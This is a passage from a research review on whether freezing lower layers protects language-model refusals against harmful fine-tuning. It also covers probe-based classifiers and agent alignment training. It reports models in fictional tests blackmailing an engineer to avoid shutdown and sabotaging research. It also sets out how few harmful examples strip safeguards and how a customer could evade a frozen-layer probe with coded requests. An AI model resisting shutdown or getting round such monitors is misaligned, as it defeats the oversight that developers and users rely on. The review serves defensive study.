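As the last column shows, freezing the lower layers moved the damage higher in the network, so refusal returned only when Lee and colleagues replaced hidden states in higher layers. The shift was largest in Llama, where they also tried freezing different numbers of lower layers. The transition stayed at layer 15 when they froze layers 0 to 5, but it moved to layer 27 or 28 when they froze layers 0 to 17, and to about layer 30 when they froze layers 0 to 23.

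Copying hidden states in the opposite direction supports this. When Lee and colleagues put hidden states from the partly frozen, damaged Llama into the original model at layer 28, the original stopped refusing completely. When the hidden states put in at that layer came from a model trained on harmless data, the original kept 78 to 85% of its refusals.

Freezing many more layers preserved refusals in only some models. When only the top layer was trained, Llama refused 0 to 3% of harmful requests afterwards, while OLMo-2-13B still refused 90 to 96%. However, a customer who can train only one layer out of 40 may not be able to teach the model much.

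Lee and colleagues also retested the bands of layers that SPPFT freezes, using full fine-tuning as in the original method, on the four models for which Li, Yao and colleagues had reported them (two Llama models, Gemma and Phi-3). After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with these bands frozen, the models refused 0 to 19% of harmful requests, down from at least 93% before. Gemma refused the most, at 12 to 19%, compared with 1 to 9% when no layers were frozen. Lee and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of freezing the published band from that of freezing an equally wide band higher up in any of the four models.

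The layers below the band are part of the reason. In the six-model experiment, training only the bottom four layers reduced refusal to 32% or less in every model. All four published bands start at layer 6 or above, so freezing any of them leaves those bottom layers trainable.

### Lost refusals and harmful answers

Those figures count explicit refusals, meaning coherent replies whose opening contains a phrase such as "I cannot". A model can stop using such phrases without giving any harmful help, so Lee and colleagues also used Llama-Guard-3, a model trained to classify unsafe text, to rate every reply. The table gives the percentage of replies rated unsafe after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples.

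| Model | Before training | No freeze | Lower layers frozen | Same number of upper layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4–5 | 94–98 | 89–92 | 96–97 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0 | 89–94 | 53–74 | 89–92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0 | 84–94 | 49–72 | 84–88 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0 | 89–95 | 23–63 | 88–96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 | 77–89 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 6–9 | 87–96 | 70–86 | 92–97 |

Freezing the lower layers reduced harmful content in all six models, slightly in Llama and substantially in OLMo-2-13B. Freezing the same number of upper layers mostly didn't, so which layers are frozen matters even where freezing fails to preserve refusals.

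In the frozen runs, 30% of replies were rated safe even though a phrase-matching test found no refusal in them, compared with 7% without freezing. Nearly all of these replies were fluent, and two-thirds included a legal or ethical warning. When asked to teach people cyberbullying, the frozen Llama answered, "No, it's best to be respectful and kind when interacting with others online." Most people would call that a refusal, but the test counts it as a lost one.

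The refusal figures therefore overstate the failure somewhat. Still, no provider could accept a model that gives unsafe answers to between a quarter and nine-tenths of harmful requests when the original model did so for fewer than one in ten.

### How much harmful data a freeze withstands

With fewer harmful examples, the same freeze can work well. The table gives refusal rates for the five models on which Lee and colleagues could compare smaller numbers of harmful examples.

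| Model | Harmful examples | No freeze (%) | Lower layers frozen (%) | Same number of upper layers frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5 | 91–96 | 16–24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18 | 95–98 | 30–50 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5 | 21–52 | 1–5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2 | 33–60 | 26–35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13 | 85–93 | 80–87 |

In Llama and OLMo-2-7B, freezing the lower layers kept refusals near their original level, while freezing the same number of upper layers preserved them much less well. In Yi, freezing the lower or the upper layers worked about equally well, so the benefit there may come just from training fewer layers.

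With more than half its layers frozen, Llama still refused harmful requests after fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, but its refusals had collapsed by 25. Without freezing, five examples were enough to remove them. Freezing was a real improvement on this model, but a determined attacker could overcome it with almost no extra effort.

Much of the disagreement between the three studies comes from the number of fine-tuning examples and what they contained. Zheng and colleagues used ten examples, a number that the Llama model with frozen layers could also withstand. Their examples changed the model's identity and didn't demonstrate harmful answers. Lee and colleagues froze the same six bottom layers in one of their Llama runs, which makes the comparison fairly direct. In that run, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still removed nearly all refusals. The models differ (Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B-Chat),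 so the comparison doesn't show which of the other differences mattered most.

Whether a study counts refusal phrases or harmful answers explains less of the difference in results. Li, Yao and colleagues counted harmful answers, which could make freezing look more effective than counting refusals would. But when Lee and colleagues froze the published band of layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-Guard, which also judges harmful content, still rated 90 to 99% of replies unsafe. The harmful training data more likely explains that result. Freezing can preserve more safety behaviour when the data is milder. For example, Li and Kim froze about 7% of Llama-2's units and prevented roughly half of the damage from fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

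Lee and colleagues describe their test as one in which the attacker knows which layers are frozen. But this knowledge may not matter much for a simple freeze, because training changes the unfrozen weights whether or not the person who supplied the data knows which ones they are.

A provider could reject a wholly harmful dataset, so it is more likely to face one that mixes harmful and ordinary examples. Lee and colleagues simulated this by training Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, most of them ordinary.

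| Harmful share of the 100 examples | Refusal, no freeze (%) | Refusal, layers 0–17 frozen (%) | Unsafe replies, no freeze (%) | Unsafe replies, layers 0–17 frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10 | 74–92 | 78–94 | 8–16 |
| 15% | 0–2 | 8–14 | 82–98 | 42–66 |
| 35% | 0–2 | 0–4 | 98–100 | 64–86 |

At 5%, the freeze preserved most refusals and the model still learned its task. Its loss on new task examples fell from 1.94 to about 1.54, nearly nine-tenths of the improvement it made without a freeze, when the loss fell to about 1.49. At 15%, the model lost most of its refusals.

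Freezing layers could help a company that fine-tunes on customer-service records containing a few abusive exchanges nobody noticed. It offers little protection against someone who wants to remove the safeguards, because that person chooses how much harmful data to include. The provider can't always tell the two apart.

A 5% limit may not be safe even when the contamination is accidental. Five per cent of 100 examples is five, and freezing also protected Llama against five harmful examples when they were the only training data. If the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, a customer with 10,000 records could include 100 harmful ones at a contamination rate of only 1%. A large amount of ordinary data might dilute their effect, but Lee and colleagues didn't test datasets of that size.

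A provider can also use safety-sensitive layers to find the bad examples before training starts, and Li and colleagues designed their method to do this. The layers must carry useful information for the filtering to work, but safety can also depend on other layers.

### Finding a behaviour and protecting it

A small example shows how the patching result and the freezing result can both be true, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose a request has a harm score of 2. The lower layers multiply it by u, the upper layers multiply it by v, and the model refuses if the result is above 1. In the original model, u = v = 1, so the result is 2 and the model refuses.

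Suppose harmful training lowers u to 0.4 and v to 0.9. The result is 2 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the model complies. Restoring the lower layers' original output raises the result to 2 × 1 × 0.9 = 1.8, and the model refuses again. The restoration correctly locates the important damage in the lower layers. Now suppose a provider freezes u at 1 and someone repeats the training. If v falls to 0.4, the result is 0.8, and the model still complies.

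Patching tests whether the changes that training made in the upper layers were enough to remove refusal. Freezing the lower layers protects refusal only if no change that training could make in the upper layers would remove it, which is a much stronger condition. Lee and colleagues found signs in Llama that the layers still being trained change more to compensate for the frozen ones. As they froze more layers, the total size of the weight changes fell to 0.55 times its value without a freeze, but the average change in each trainable matrix rose to 1.57 times its earlier value.

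Work on editing facts had already given reason for caution. In causal tracing, a kind of patching, researchers disrupt a model's processing of a fact, then restore hidden states one at a time to see which of them brings the fact back. As Lee and colleagues recount, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the layer that causal tracing identifies is not the best one to edit.

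Protecting a behaviour is harder than editing a fact. An editor needs only one layer where the change works, so a poor method of choosing the layer just makes the edit somewhat worse. But a freeze fails to protect a behaviour if fine-tuning can remove it through any of the layers left unfrozen.

Different methods of locating refusal also give different results. Lee and colleagues looked for the last layers that write to the refusal direction in the original models. These layers were above the transition depth in two models and below it in two others. A provider would have to decide which result to trust before choosing where to freeze, and freezing up to either point would still leave some layers trainable.

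They ran into a similar problem when repairing damaged models. In four models, removing the two strongest components of the weight change restored refusal on 76 to 100% of harmful requests, which fits the view that safety depends on a small change. But in another set of Llama runs, the repair restored refusal on 85% of requests after one pass over the harmful data and only 34% after eight. It failed completely against an attacker who had planned for it.

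All the attacks used supervised training on up to 100 harmful examples at a time, all from one collection, and Lee and colleagues tested a full range of frozen prefixes only on Llama. A different training method might damage safety behaviour in different layers. These limits matter less for the main conclusion, because one simple attack that works on six models is enough to show that this freeze isn't a reliable defence.

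### Constraining hidden states instead of layers

If training can work around frozen layers, a provider might instead protect the internal signal for refusal and let the rest of the hidden state change. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) takes this approach. It keeps all the model's original weights fixed and trains small modules that edit hidden states at chosen layers and tokens as the model runs.

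Before training, they find a small set of directions that control refusal in each of those layers, building on Wollschläger and colleagues' work on concept cones. If a module adds an edit d to a hidden state, the training loss becomes

task loss + λ × average of ‖Pd‖²,

where Pd is the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The rest of the edit carries no penalty, so the model can learn its new task in the thousands of remaining dimensions.

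Asif and Amiri trained several models on ten harmful examples. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B in per cent, alongside those for ordinary LoRA and two earlier methods that also act on hidden states, Circuit Breaker and RepBend.

| Method | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, JailbreakBench | Replies with the top harm score, AdvBench | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
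| LoRA | 70.5 | 75.0 | 67 | 76.0 |
| Circuit Breaker | 23.0 | 27.0 | 34 | 73.0 |
| RepBend | 12.0 | 14.5 | 28 | 70.5 |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9 | 1.8 | 21 | 67.0 |

RefusalGuard prevented almost all the damage, as measured by attack success, but it scored nine points lower than LoRA in mathematics and 6.5 points lower on each of two other general tests. The pattern was similar for Gemma-2-9B.

The third column is less reassuring, because about a fifth of RefusalGuard's replies apparently received the highest score for harmfulness. Attack success and the refusal rate always add up to 100% in these results, so attack success seems to mean only that the model didn't refuse. A model can refuse 99% of requests and also give seriously harmful help with 21% of them only if it sometimes begins with a refusal and then helps anyway, or if one of the two scores is unreliable. Measured by the harm score,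 RefusalGuard reduces the damage by about two-thirds, which is the best result in the table but far from complete protection.

These results don't show that RefusalGuard is better than freezing. The main comparison uses ten harmful examples, and the simple freeze also kept Llama-3.1-8B refusing after that many. The freeze failed between 10 and 25 examples, so a more informative test would use 25, 50 and 100, and have someone actively try to get round the penalty.

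The penalty may also miss some damage because it applies only to the direct edit at each layer. An edit that avoids the refusal directions in a lower layer can still change what the layers above compute, including the strength of their refusal signal. Freezing the lower layers, by contrast, keeps their hidden states completely fixed but places no limit on what the upper layers do with them.

Qi and colleagues' method constrains the first few tokens of a reply, so it doesn't depend on knowing which layers or directions produce refusal. It also held up against fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, ten times as many as in the RefusalGuard comparison. Like the other two methods, it works only while the provider controls the training.

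## What this means for fine-tuning frontier models

The clearest published use of frozen lower layers at a frontier lab is in a classifier that screens requests to a chat model. Anthropic calls such models constitutional classifiers because they learn from synthetic examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Running Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate classifier for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to running costs. To reduce this cost, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to reuse computation that the larger model was already doing.

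### A classifier on shared layers

One of their designs adds a branch near the top of the main model. The layers below the branch stay frozen and compute hidden states for the prompt as usual. The original upper layers use these hidden states to generate the reply, while a retrained copy of the last layer uses them to classify the prompt as harmful or not. For the classification, the software adds a question to the end of the prompt, which the branch completes with "harmful" or "not".

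Anthropic could have trained the main model to make the judgement itself, but that would have risked side effects on its other abilities and made the safeguard harder to patch.

The training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons. Some used jailbreak templates, other languages or ciphers. The roughly 6,500 harmful test prompts included disguises absent from the training data, and about 2,500 came from people who had attacked an earlier set of classifiers. The table compares the main designs with separate classifiers from the same model family.

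| Design | Illustrative cost (% of running the main model) | Detection performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 0.1 | Below a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 0.1 | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe after the added question | 3 | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25 | About equal to a separate model costing 25% |

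The compute figures are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential. Most of the 4.25% overhead seems to come from processing the added question, since the probe that uses the same question adds 3% without retraining any layer.

Retraining more layers didn't clearly help. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried retraining the last 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, at most half of the model. All these versions scored slightly below a fully retrained copy, and they differed from each other by no more than the variation between runs. The researchers used a learning rate inversely proportional to the number of trained layers, a relation Chen and colleagues also found. A badly chosen rate is therefore a less likely explanation for these results than in most such comparisons.

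On text like the training data, the branches had a much higher loss than fully trained models that did equally well on the test. Judged by that loss alone, the branches looked like far smaller models. The researchers think the larger model underneath helped the branches generalise to unfamiliar attacks. Kumar and colleagues found something similar with image classifiers, where freezing slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data and increased it by more on shifted data.

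This is the closest anyone has come so far to testing disguised requests on a frozen prefix, and the result is encouraging. But the added question includes an instruction to flag "suspiciously unintelligible content", and one of the forbidden categories was teaching the model new ciphers. The branch might have scored well on ciphers by flagging all of them, like the upper layers in the earlier example that learned to refuse any coded text. A chat model that did the same would refuse users who sent coded text for harmless reasons.

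Nobody attacked these classifiers directly. The people who wrote the attack prompts were targeting Claude 3.5 models and had no access to the Claude 3 model that the branches used. An attacker who can try again after every rejection might quickly find the weaknesses of a single retrained layer.

### Why detecting harm is easier than changing conduct

To detect harm, the upper layers only need to use a distinction that the lower layers already represent. In early experiments at Anthropic, linear probes worked well all the way up to the last layer. Some detectors need no training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected existing neurons in open-weight models based on what makes them fire. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers.

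Changing a model's behavior is harder than detection because the upper layers have to act on the distinction throughout a reply that may run to thousands of tokens, without damaging the model's writing or coding. A detection branch can lose the ability to write without affecting the reply, since the original upper layers still produce it. Zhu and colleagues had no separate copy of the original upper layers to produce replies when they trained only the top layers of Llama with DPO, and the model's conversation score fell below its starting level.

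Mistakes also matter less in a classifier. A service can send a doubtful request to a second, better classifier before deciding what to do, whereas a chat model that wrongly starts to help has already given part of the answer. The one-layer result is therefore good evidence that the frozen layers of a large model carry enough information about harm, but much weaker evidence that one trainable layer could make the model behave well.

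### What production classifiers do

Anthropic's later production system reuses the main model's hidden states without retraining any of its layers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. When the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange, and the final score is a weighted sum of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

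The system judges each reply together with its prompt, partly because attackers had learned to split a forbidden question across code and have the model reassemble it. Such attacks often became detectable once the model started to reply.

Unlike the 2025 designs, this system faced people trying to defeat it. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Anthropic has since automated part of this work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported in October 2026 that the company had met its goal of developing an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined.

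Google chose a similar combination for Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and paired them with a language model that checks uncertain cases. When the language model checked about 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. But the probes generalised poorly from short prompts to long ones until the researchers redesigned them, and the new designs did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

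Google's probe reads hidden states from one layer in the middle of the model, while Anthropic's reads them from every layer. Versions of Anthropic's probe that used fewer layers let more attacks through. The choice of layers matters if a provider wants the probe to keep working after someone fine-tunes the model.

### A probe on frozen layers

Freezing a prefix has a second use that doesn't depend on preserving refusal. Let h(x) be the hidden state after the last frozen layer for a text x, and let a linear probe compute the score

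s(x) = w·h(x) + b.

Fine-tuning the layers above does not change h(x) if the token embeddings are frozen too. If the provider also keeps w and b the same, a text gets the same score before and after training, apart from rounding.

If no layers are frozen, fine-tuning can shift a probe's scores so far that its old cut-off no longer works, as Lee and colleagues found in the models they had damaged. Freezing the lower layers prevents this for a probe that reads those layers, because the same input still gets the same score. A provider with thousands of customer versions of one model could therefore calibrate a single probe and use it on all of them.

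The probe would keep working even when the freeze fails to preserve refusal. For instance, when Llama lost its refusals with layers 0 to 17 frozen, a probe on layer 17 would still have given each request the same score as before fine-tuning, and the provider could have blocked high-scoring requests before the model answered.

A probe like Google's keeps this guarantee in full if every layer up to the one it reads is frozen. Anthropic's keeps only part of it, because its score sums a term from each layer, and only the terms from frozen layers stay fixed. Monitoring an agent may also require freezing many layers. In Qwen3-4B, the best probe for harmful conduct over a whole task was at layer 22 of 36, so freezing everything through that layer would leave only 13 layers for the customer to train.

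An unchanging score can also be a weakness. A dishonest customer could train the upper layers to treat "cake recipe" as code for something dangerous. The frozen layers would still represent a request for a cake recipe, so the probe would still score it as harmless.

The guarantee also applies only to a given text, and fine-tuning changes the text that the model writes. If the retrained model answers the cake request in plain language, each dangerous word passes through the frozen layers when the model produces the next one, and the probe may catch it. But if the model has learned to answer in code, the probe has to classify text unlike its training data. Even a harmless change, such as much longer replies, could make harmful passages harder to detect if the probe's scores are averaged over the whole text. If five tokens in a row score 1 for harm in a text of 1,000 tokens and the rest score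 0, the average is only 0.005. The moving average that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used, which gives half the weight to the newest token, would peak at 0.97.

Laboratories increasingly need monitors that read hidden states. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A probe on frozen lower layers would only partly meet this need, because it would miss any reasoning in the layers above it.

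### Fine-tuning services and open weights

A provider can enforce a freeze only if it runs the training. The table shows what eight developers offered when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were current, according to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

| Developer | Models that customers could fine-tune through a service | Weights released |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | None listed |
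| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano; o4-mini with reinforcement learning | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite | Gemma family |
| Meta | None listed | Llama 4 Maverick |
| xAI | None listed | Grok 1 |
| DeepSeek | None listed | Its frontier models, including R1 |
| Z.ai | None listed | GLM-4.6 |
| Alibaba | None listed | Qwen3 family, but not Qwen3-Max |

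Only Google sold fine-tuning of the model listed as its flagship, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic and OpenAI offered it on older or smaller models.

OpenAI's part of the table is going out of date, because all three of its models listed there for supervised fine-tuning are being withdrawn from its API. The trade site Digital Matters reported that GPT-4.1 nano was due to shut down on 23 October 2026, along with versions that customers had fine-tuned (*OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23*, 2026), and that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will follow on 14 January 2027 (*The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14*, 2026).

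Because of retirements like these, a provider would have to choose which layers to freeze for each new base model. Lee and colleagues could restore refusal at depths that varied widely between models, so a boundary that suits one model may not suit the next.

Because 25 harmful examples were enough to overcome the freeze in Llama, a provider that froze the lower layers would still need to check the training data, add refusal examples and test the finished model. The survey notes that Anthropic and Google had safety measures on their fine-tuning services, but it doesn't indicate that these included freezing layers.

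Nobody can enforce a freeze on a model with open weights, and whoever runs the model can also leave out the probe or the classifier. They may not need to train anything, given how little compute Arditi and colleagues needed to remove the refusal direction. The survey lists no tamper-resistant safeguards on any of the released models, which came from seven of the eight developers. Developers can still freeze layers while training such a model, but that doesn't protect it after release.

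### Honesty and conduct as an agent

None of the freezing experiments described so far measured whether a model reports its work honestly or stays within its permissions as an agent. Anthropic's experience suggests that results on refusal can't replace such tests. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted of chat conversations without tools. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues conclude that this was enough when people used models mainly for chat, but left gaps in how the models behaved as agents. In fictional scenarios, for example, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

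The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option after each of several kinds of additional training. The three tests covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples added | Tokens (millions) | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI declines the harmful option in similar scenarios | about 30 | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics and values | about 30 | 3% |
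| The same, with more examples | about 85 | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

The advice examples were all ordinary conversations in which the user had to make the difficult choice. They worked as well as the largest set of closely matched scenarios while using about 1/28 of the data. The model trained on them also did better overall on a separate, automated audit of its behaviour. Training directly on scenarios like the test had improved the test score without a matching improvement in the audits.

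Tests of freezing should include scenarios unlike the training data, because a model with frozen lower layers might learn to decline every scenario that resembles that data and still behave badly elsewhere. So might a model with all its layers trained, as the second row shows even for similar scenarios. A useful comparison would train both models on the advice examples and test them as agents.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller series of experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

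Freezing the lower layers is probably riskiest at this stage. The researchers think the documents work partly by giving the model new knowledge about Claude's character, and Zheng and colleagues found that freezing the bottom layers made it harder for a model to learn new facts. It may be safer to train every layer on the documents first and consider freezing only afterwards. The order matters even without freezing. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had trained on beforehand. If a developer froze the lower layers after training on the documents, any changes the documents had made to those layers would remain throughout fine-tuning.

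Good generalisation still seems to be the exception. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results Kutasov and colleagues published seven months earlier, in which the advice examples succeeded where more obvious training data had failed. The two accounts give little reason to expect that if a model with frozen lower layers has learned to refuse, it will also have learned to be honest.

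Reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily to train agents, adds another uncertainty. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, compared more than 12 ways of restricting which weights can change while a model learns mathematics by reinforcement learning. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model began with an average score of 40.5% and reached 44.9% when they trained all its weights. A variant of LoRA called DoRA reached 46.6%, and freezing one of LoRA's two matrices did no harm. VeRA, which trains only small scaling vectors, reached 40.7%, barely above the starting score.

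Yin and colleagues also found that rank-1 updates were too restrictive, but Thinking Machines had found that rank-1 LoRA matched full training on mathematics. The difference may come from the learning rate, which Yin and colleagues kept the same for every method. They applied LoRA and its variants at every depth, so their results don't show which layers reinforcement learning needs to train, either in general or for safe conduct.

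### What laboratories disclose

Outsiders can't tell from the laboratories' own accounts whether Anthropic or Google freezes any part of its main models during safety training. Anthropic gives the number of layers it retrained in its classifier experiments but not the number in the model, so readers can't work out what share of the model one layer represents. Google places its probe in the middle of Gemini without naming the layer. Kutasov and colleagues describe their documents, conversations and training stages in detail, but don't specify which weights each stage updated.

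Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models with fewer than 35 billion parameters. The largest language model of known size in the layer-selection experiments was OLMo2-32B, which Zhao and colleagues tested on mathematics. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained selected layers of a 14-billion-parameter model for refusal, and Lee and colleagues' main test of freezing as a defence used six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

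Qwen3-235B, one of the open models in the survey, is about seven times the size of OLMo2-32B. Unlike OLMo2-32B, it has many alternative feed-forward networks in each layer and uses only a few of them for any one token, so training on a small safety dataset might leave much of an unfrozen layer almost unchanged. The experiments on ordinary transformers can't show how freezing would work in such a model.

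Freezing could be more or less useful in a larger model. The lower layers may represent disguised requests better, which would leave less for safety training to change there. The strong performance of Anthropic's one-layer branch is some evidence for this. But the upper layers may also have more capacity to work around a freeze when someone trains the model on harmful data. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to emergent misalignment, though they didn't freeze any layers. Kutasov and colleagues, who worked mainly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, say they have no systematic evidence of how their methods scale.
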